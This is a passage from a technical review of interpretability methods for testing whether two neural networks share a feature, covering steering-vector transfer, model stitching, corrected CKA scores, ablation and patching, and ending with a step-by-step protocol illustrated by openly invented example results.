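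The rotations carried useful steering vectors between language models. At middle depth, a rotated vector made the intended word the top prediction 95.5% of the time, compared with 91.7% for ridge and 98.2% for the target model's own vector. Its side effects on other words were somewhat less accurate than ridge's.

### From words to images

Murphy and Brostow then carried word vectors into models that process or generate images. Qwen3-VL-2B answers questions about photographs, and SDXL generates images from text. The image classifiers learned only from photographs and class numbers, with no text. The table gives the main results on held-out concepts:

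| Transfer | Outcome | Rotation | Ridge | Target's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model to Qwen3-VL-2B | Names the new object | 87% | 84% | 99% |
| Language model to SDXL | Draws the new object | 55% | 66% | 89% |
| Language model to image classifier | Rise in the class's relative logit | 3.10 | 3.68 | 13.5 |
| Image classifier to language model | Rise in the word's relative logit | 3.11 | 3.66 | 15.7 |

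For Qwen3-VL, they fitted the rotation on 1,446 words and tested it on 12 object classes. To change a dog into an elephant, they subtracted the vector for "dog" from the one for "elephant", rotated the result, and added it to the model's internal representation of the image. When they used two dog photographs side by side and changed one half, the model named the new object in that half alone 92% of the time, compared with 90% for a real photograph of the new object and 0% for the shuffled control. When asked about properties such as having legs or wheels, the steered model gave the right answer for the new object 74% of the time, compared with 6% without steering.

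The rotation's small lead over ridge depends on the steering strength, which Murphy and Brostow chose separately for each map. At the strength chosen for ridge, ridge reached 85% and the rotation 72%.

Qwen3-VL and SDXL learned from images paired with text, which could have aligned them with language models, but this explanation does not apply to the image classifiers. Murphy and Brostow fitted rotations on about 585 class names, excluding close relatives of the test classes, and tested them on 120 other classes. The effect was positive in both directions for all 437 pairs of a classifier and a language model, and close to zero in the shuffled controls.

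The transfer was still quite coarse. The rotated vectors had only 20–23% of the effect of the target's own vectors, and in the classifiers, about two-thirds of the rise was shared with closely related classes. The intended class rose more than any of them in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance. Rotated ordinary activations had 26% of the effect of the target's own activation vector from language model to classifier and 44% in the other direction, so defining vectors by their effect on outputs gave no clear advantage over ordinary activations here.

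Video classifiers matched one another more closely. Murphy and Brostow fitted rotations on 318 human actions and tested them on 80 others. An average of 48–68% of clips received the intended label, depending on the group of models, compared with at most 0.2% for shuffled rotations.

However, when image encoders were trained without labels and given a simple classifier afterwards, their output-based vectors agreed with language models less than when the encoders' layers were random. Agreement also fell as the encoders grew. Murphy and Brostow suggest that this alignment requires training the whole model to produce meaningful labels or words, although the video encoder V-JEPA 2 aligned well when given a more complex classifier after training.

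### How close is the relation to a rotation?

Murphy and Brostow show that two models' word vectors differ by a rotation and a scale factor if and only if the inner products in one model are proportional to those in the other. In practice the match is partial. On a score where 1 means an exact rotation, late layers of language models reached 0.77, compared with 0.40 when the words were shuffled. When Murphy and Brostow steered each model with its own word vectors, the side effects in models from different families had a rank correlation of only about 0.45.

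They also give a reason to treat the angles between vectors as meaningful. Most language models rescale each activation by its length before the next layer uses it. Stretching the activations unevenly would therefore change the model's behaviour, because the next layer's linear weights couldn't undo the stretch after this rescaling. This means that what each model computes fixes its angles, but it doesn't imply that two models will have the same angles.

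The comparison with ridge is not always a strong test of the rotation claim. Ridge maps from image classifiers to language models did best with a penalty so large that they were close to the cross-covariance, from which Procrustes also takes its directions. Fewer than 600 classes may have been too little data to estimate separate gains. The results for maps between language models are more convincing because those maps used 6,000 words.

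Another of their experiments is close to the rotation test that Sadeghi and Becker did not run. They fitted rotations between four instruction-tuned models on ordinary activations for 6,000 words, then used the rotations to transfer steering vectors for seven character traits. The transferred vectors moved every trait they could test in the right direction, with an average of 57% of the effect of the target model's own vector. Sadeghi and Becker's ridge maps kept an average of 58% for truthfulness and 75% for sentiment. The two methods can't be ranked by these averages because the models and behaviours differ, but there is no sign in them that switching to a rotation would remove the steering loss.

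## Tests that tell a shared feature from one that can merely be predicted

A carried probe can score well, and a carried vector can change behaviour, even when the two models don't share the feature. In the running example, a correlation of 0.5 between *u* and *v* let the map predict 68% of the second target coordinate's variance, although the source lacks *v*. On text where *u* and *v* vary independently, the same map predicts only 20%, a drop that can't be predicted from the first score alone. A map fitted on such text would reach 36%.

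### Stitched networks that succeed for the wrong reason

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found a reason to doubt that stitching is a stricter test than prediction, though it looks stricter because the target's later layers have to use the mapped activation. They trained 16 small image classifiers, with 10 to 18 layers each, to over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They joined all 256 ordered pairs at every combination of blocks, training each map so that the joined network gave correct final answers.

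They could join a late block of one network to almost any earlier block of another and still get close to 90% accuracy, even though the activation then went through several stages of processing twice. Joining an early block to a much later one worked badly. They had expected each block to be compatible with one or two blocks at a similar depth. Joins to untrained networks mostly failed, so the maps were not simply solving the task themselves.

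Hernandez and colleagues saw two possible explanations. Late activations may keep enough information, if only about the class, for the earlier layers to use. Or the map may produce activations that don't normally occur in the receiving network but that it happens to classify correctly. To distinguish between them, they measured how far the mapped activations were from the receiving network's own. Maps trained on the task were usually further away than maps trained to reproduce those activations, but the difference was too small and inconsistent to settle the question.

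Balogh and Jelasity got a clearer answer. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10. For each layer, they looked for the most similar layer, first in the same network and then in one from another training run. The correct match is the layer itself in the first case and the layer at the same depth in the second. The table shows how often each similarity measure gave the correct match, along with the rate expected from guessing among 8 ResNet blocks or 12 transformer blocks.

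| Measure of similarity | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Other run, ResNet | Other run, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, map trained on the task | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Accuracy, map fitted to activations | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Fitting error, map fitted to activations | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

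When the maps were trained on the task, a layer often seemed more similar to another layer than to itself. Balogh and Jelasity then trained a detector for each layer to recognise activations unlike that layer's normal ones. In most cases, the detectors could almost perfectly separate the output of these maps from the target layer's own activations. Maps fitted to the activations instead gave high accuracy only when their output looked normal.

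Balogh and Jelasity therefore recommend fitting the maps to activations. But for transformers from different runs, choosing a layer by the accuracy of such maps found the right one barely more often than guessing. Neighbouring transformer layers may be too alike for this test, since each only adds to the residual stream. These results all come from image classifiers, so they don't show how often language models have the same problem.

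### Compatible activations with different content

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, used two networks trained on data with no shared content, one to classify plain coloured images and the other to classify grey handwritten digits. They stitched the first to the second with a map, which they trained and tested on the coloured images, with each colour standing for a digit. The stitched network was 100% accurate at every layer, although no image contained a digit. The digit classifier alone was 99.0% accurate on digits.

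A classifier can accurately label even random noise passed to it through a trained map, if the noise comes in clusters. Smith and colleagues generated a cluster of random vectors for each class and fed them through a trained map into a classifier of ImageNet photographs. Accuracy was below 5% when the vectors entered at either of the two earliest points, 97% at the next point and 100% after that. The classifier's accuracy on real photographs was 76%. A network trained on photographs also worked as the front half of a birdsong classifier. At the last layer, the combined network matched ten kinds of photograph to ten bird species with 88% accuracy, compared with 78% for the birdsong classifier on birdsong.

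Simple geometry explains much of this. A linear map can send ten linearly independent cluster centres to any ten points, so it can send "red" to wherever the digit classifier puts zeros. When Smith and colleagues spread the noise clusters out until they overlapped, accuracy fell. They also joined a digit classifier to itself with every label shifted by one, so that a 7 counted as an 8, and the stitch still worked, especially in later layers. Smith and colleagues point out that a task-trained stitch may fail because training missed a map that works, whereas Balogh and Jelasity accept such a failure as evidence that two layers are incompatible.

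Smith and colleagues used labels to fit their maps. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) report in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* that the same problem occurs when maps are fitted only to activations. They trained a front network on CIFAR-10 photographs with an added pixel whose colour indicated the class. Without the pixel, this network did little better than chance. They trained the end network on ordinary photographs. On photographs with the pixel, a map fitted only to activations still made the two networks look compatible in deep layers. The end network's deep activations depend mostly on the class, which the pixel predicts just as *u* predicts *v*.

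Their remedy is to fit the map on artificial images. They start from random noise and adjust it until the front network's activation is almost the same as for a real photograph. They then train the map to reproduce the end network's response to the artificial image. If the end network also responds to this image as it does to the photograph, the map hardly changes. Otherwise, the map learns the wrong response and does badly on real photographs. In the pixel experiment, agreement with the end network's predictions quickly fell to chance.

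But this test may be too strict. Agreement also fell further for two networks that differed only in their starting weights than for a network joined to itself. Two networks can use the same features on real photographs and still react differently to images that look like noise. The method would also be hard to use on language models because text, unlike pixels, can't be adjusted gradually.

### Similarity scores that rise with model size

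Similarity scores avoid training a map through the target's later layers, but they have a bias of their own. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that CKA rises with a model's width even when the activations are unrelated. For two unrelated activations with *d* independent entries of equal variance, measured on *n* inputs, a short calculation puts the average linear CKA near

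*d*/(*n* + *d*)

With 1,024 inputs, the bias is 0.43 for 768 dimensions and 0.80 for 4,096. The variance of real activations is concentrated in fewer directions, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

Depth adds to the bias because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons and two 32-layer models give 1,024, so the deeper pair has more chances to score high by luck.

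Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling. They break the pairing between the two models' activations, recompute the score, and repeat this 200 times. If τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed, the corrected score is

(*s* − τ)/(1 − τ)

or zero if the original score *s* is below τ. When the reported result is the best match over all layers, each shuffle must apply to every layer at once, and τ comes from the best match in each shuffle.

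Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model, using 1,024 images with matching text. Before correction, CKA correlated at 0.86 with the language model's ability, which others had taken as evidence that better models converge. After correction, this fell to 0.45. A different score, which counts how many of an input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, still correlated at about 0.85 after correction. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement.

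A correlation of 0.45 is still a weak trend, so the correction greatly weakens the evidence for global convergence but doesn't eliminate it. The correction barely changes some earlier results, such as Zhou and colleagues' CKA between models of different languages, which was far above its shuffled baseline. However, agreement about neighbours is not enough to show that a linear map relates two networks, because a transformation that is far from linear can also preserve neighbours.

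A high similarity score can also mislead when it isn't due to chance. In *Model Alignment Search*, Grant (2025) trained small networks to read a series of up to 20 items and then produce the same number of response tokens. A recurrent network keeps a running count in its activation, while a transformer recounts the earlier tokens at every step. Their activations were fairly similar as measured by CKA. But when Grant exchanged parts of the activations to transfer the count from one network to the other, the receiving network's output mostly didn't match the transferred count. Both activations presumably vary with the count, but only the recurrent network uses its stored value at the next step.

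### Baselines for a prediction score

Several controls estimate how well a map would do if the models shared nothing of interest. Shuffling the pairs and refitting the map takes the least compute, and it rules out a score that comes only from having many dimensions and few inputs. Gröger and colleagues warn that the shuffles must preserve any grouping in the data. Tokens from one text resemble each other, so each text should be shuffled as a unit, or the baseline will be too low. The number of shuffles limits how small the *p*-value can be. With 200 shuffles, the minimum is 1/201, or about 0.005, so a search through 1,000 unrelated features would produce about five results that extreme by chance.

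An untrained network with the source's design is a more demanding baseline, because it still receives the same text. If its activations predict the target direction as well as the trained source's do, the prediction doesn't depend on anything the source learned. For example, untrained GPT-2 successfully predicted fMRI signals. The comparison has to use the same depth, because Hernandez and colleagues' joins to untrained networks worked in a few places near the input or output, where the map could undo the little that the untrained layers had done.

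Random vectors are a baseline for steering. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) compares a direction for switching languages with random directions of the same length, to rule out that any push of that size would have the same effect. But a random direction in thousands of dimensions lies mostly where activations barely vary, and it may hardly affect the model. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) proposes a harder baseline, the difference between two artificial activations drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones. Subtracting the model's current activation from an artificial one would be a worse choice, because part of the push would cancel the current activation.

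A second copy of the target, trained from a different random start, provides a ceiling on how well any map could reasonably be expected to do. If the source predicts 50% of a direction's variance and the second copy predicts 60%, the source reaches 83% of the ceiling. If the second copy also does badly, a poor score for the source means little. Few large language models have a published second copy, so researchers would usually have to estimate the ceiling from smaller models.

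### Choosing texts that separate the explanations

Sadeghi and Becker fitted the map on neutral text, which prevents it from learning the link between a concept's labels and whatever else distinguishes the labelled texts. The map in Smith and colleagues' experiments learned such a link, between colours and digits. But when a map fitted on neutral text fails for a concept, both models may still have that concept, because the map may be inaccurate for rare ones.

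Leaving a concept out of the fitting data ensures that a map can't succeed on that concept just by memorising where each model puts it. The fitting data should also exclude close relatives, as Murphy and Brostow did with words that share a stem, because a map fitted on "elephants" could work for "elephant" without generalising.

Neither precaution deals with features that occur together in all ordinary text. For example, legal contracts are usually formal, so a source that represents only formality could predict the target's contract direction on both neutral and held-out text. The remedy is to write equal numbers of formal contracts, casual messages about contracts, formal letters about gardening and casual messages about gardening, so that topic and formality vary independently. A source that represents only formality can't distinguish contracts from gardening in this set.

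Athanasiadis and colleagues used the same idea to detect reliance on added pixels. They compared agreement on images whose added pixels matched the class with agreement on images where the pixels were swapped between classes. Agreement that disappears after the swap must have come from the pixels. Researchers can use this method to separate a feature only from the accompanying features they have thought of.

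### Removing a direction and refitting

Another way to test a prediction is to remove the candidate feature from the source, refit the map, and see how much worse it predicts the target direction. Refitting is essential because without it, the score falls even if the remaining source directions could have predicted the target direction.

It also matters which direction is removed. Let *z* be a label for the concept and *c* the covariance between the label and each entry of the source activation. For a yes-or-no label, *c* points along the mean difference between texts with and without the concept. *Steering the Language Axis* gives the standard formula for removing a direction *d* of length one from an activation with mean *μ*:

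*x*′ = *x* − ((*x* − *μ*)·*d*)*d*

If *d* points along *c*, the covariance between *x*′ and the label is exactly zero on the texts used to compute *c*. The covariance between *Mx*′ and the label is then also zero for every matrix *M*, so no linear map applied to *x*′ can produce an output that correlates with the label on those texts.

Removing the best probe's direction instead usually fails, because what remains still correlates with the concept. Suppose the concept is *s* + *u* in the running example, where the source activation is (3*s*, *u*). The best probe is (1/3, 1), which recovers the concept exactly. After that direction is removed, a new probe still has a correlation of 0.62 with the concept. The covariance between the activation and the concept is (3, 1), and removing that direction leaves a correlation of zero.

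If the score hardly changes after removal and refitting, the map's prediction along the target direction came mostly from something other than the concept, although the models might still share the concept. A large fall shows that the prediction depended on the removed direction, but not that this direction represents the same feature as the target direction. On ordinary text, the mean difference for contracts includes formality, so removing it would also lower the score of a prediction based only on formality. The test is therefore much more informative on texts that separate contracts from formality.

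### Patching the mapped feature into the target

A target direction may be easy to predict and yet have no effect on what the target does. Patching tests this by inserting the mapped value and observing the target's behaviour. To change one feature and leave the rest of the activation alone, let *w* be the target's probe for it, *t* its steering vector, *y* the target's current activation and *ŷ* the mapped activation from a different text. The patched activation is

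*y*′ = *y* + *t*(*w*·*ŷ* − *w*·*y*)/(*w*·*t*)

This moves the target along *t* until its probe score equals that of the mapped activation.

Replacing the whole activation is a weaker test than exchanging only the part that controls behaviour. In Grant's counting networks, a stitching map of rank two transferred the behaviour almost perfectly, while the partial exchange required at least four dimensions. Stitching needs just one adequate activation for each possible answer, and the map may build it from directions that the source model doesn't use. To avoid this, Grant's method learns a rotation for each model that gathers the relevant content into a few coordinates. It then exchanges those coordinates between models in both directions, and between inputs within each model. The exchanges within a model make its rotation less likely to include directions that the model doesn't use.

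Even a small patch can create an activation that the target never produces on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple example. Suppose a model's activations for some class fill a circle of radius one. Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. They found that three common methods, including patching along a mean difference, produce activations outside the model's usual distribution in practice.

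The unusual part of a patched activation is harmless if the later layers ignore it. But Grant and colleagues also constructed networks in which a patch produces the expected answer through a pathway that normal activations never use, so the experiment seems to confirm a false hypothesis. It helps to compare the patch with one made from the target's own activation on the same text, because the two should have similar effects and produce them in similar ways.

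*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, checks each patched activation *a* by computing its Mahalanobis distance from normal activations with mean *μ* and covariance Σ:

*D* = √((*a* − *μ*)ᵀΣ⁻¹(*a* − *μ*))

By default, the library flags distances above 2 and treats a flagged patch as suspect if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference in output. A threshold of 2 is far too low for a whole activation unless the distance is rescaled first, because normal activations in *d* dimensions have distances around √*d*, or 64 in 4,096 dimensions. A better threshold is one that only 5% of new, unpatched activations exceed. The check can still miss unusual activations when normal ones lie on a curved shape, such as the circles that models use for days of the week.

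### A protocol for one candidate feature

The contract feature can serve as an example. Suppose a crosscoder or a probe has suggested that the target has such a feature, and the question is whether a given source shares it. A crosscoder's own label of "shared" or "exclusive" is only a starting point, since the sparsity penalty can make shared features look exclusive. The cheapest tests come first, and the researcher fixes all thresholds in advance:

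1. **Check that the target uses the feature.** Its probe should work on the balanced set of contract and gardening texts, and its steering vector should change the target's answers about contracts more than 95% of covariance-matched random vectors do. If it fails, there is no feature to compare.
2. **Look for the feature in the source directly.** Train a probe on the source with labelled texts from the balanced set, and steer the source along the mean difference. This needs no map, so a positive result shows that the source has and uses the concept even if the map later fails.
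3. **Fit the maps.** Use neutral text without any contracts to fit one map from the source, one from an untrained source, one from a second copy of the target, and several with shuffled texts. Check that the main map predicts other features that are equally rare and known to exist in both models.
4. **Score the target direction.** Measure how much of its variance each map predicts on new balanced texts, and divide the source's score by that of the second copy.
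5. **Remove and refit.** Use some of the balanced texts to find the source's mean difference, remove it, refit the map, and score the target direction again on the others.
6. **Patch.** Insert the mapped value into the target, and compare the effect with patches from the target's own activation, from an unrelated text and from covariance-matched random vectors. Discard patches that fall outside the normal range.

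The invented results below illustrate the verdicts for three sources and one target. The second copy of the target predicts 68% of the direction's variance on the balanced texts, and the untrained and shuffled maps predict almost none.

| Test | Source A | Source B | Source C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source's own probe, balanced texts (guessing gives 50%) | 96% | 51% | 93% |
| Steering the source changes its answers | Yes | No | Yes |
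| Variance predicted, ordinary text | 60% | 45% | 55% |
| Variance predicted, balanced texts | 57% | 4% | 35% |
| Variance predicted after removal and refitting | 10% | 4% | 28% |
| Patch effect, share of the target's own | 75% | 3% | 30% |

Source A shares the feature. Its prediction reaches 84% of the ceiling and depends on the right direction, and the target responds to the mapped value. A reasonable rule would require the prediction to reach at least 80% of the ceiling and to fall by at least half when that direction is removed. It would also require that patching in the mapped value has at least half the effect of patching in the target's own value.

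For source B, the 45% on ordinary text came from formality and disappeared on the balanced texts. The feature is therefore specific to the target, provided that the second copy predicts the direction well, the map works for comparable features, and neither more fitting data nor a nonlinear map raises the score. Without these checks, a poor map would look the same as a missing feature.

The result for source C is undecided. It has a contract feature and uses it, but the map predicts the target's direction mostly from something else, and the patch has only a weak effect. The two models may represent contracts differently, or the neutral text may have contained too little legal language to fit the map along that direction. Adding unlabelled legal text to the fitting data and repeating steps 3 to 6 on new balanced texts could distinguish these cases. If the score and patch effect rise to source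 A's levels, the feature is shared. Otherwise the result stays undecided, because the source clearly has the concept in some form.
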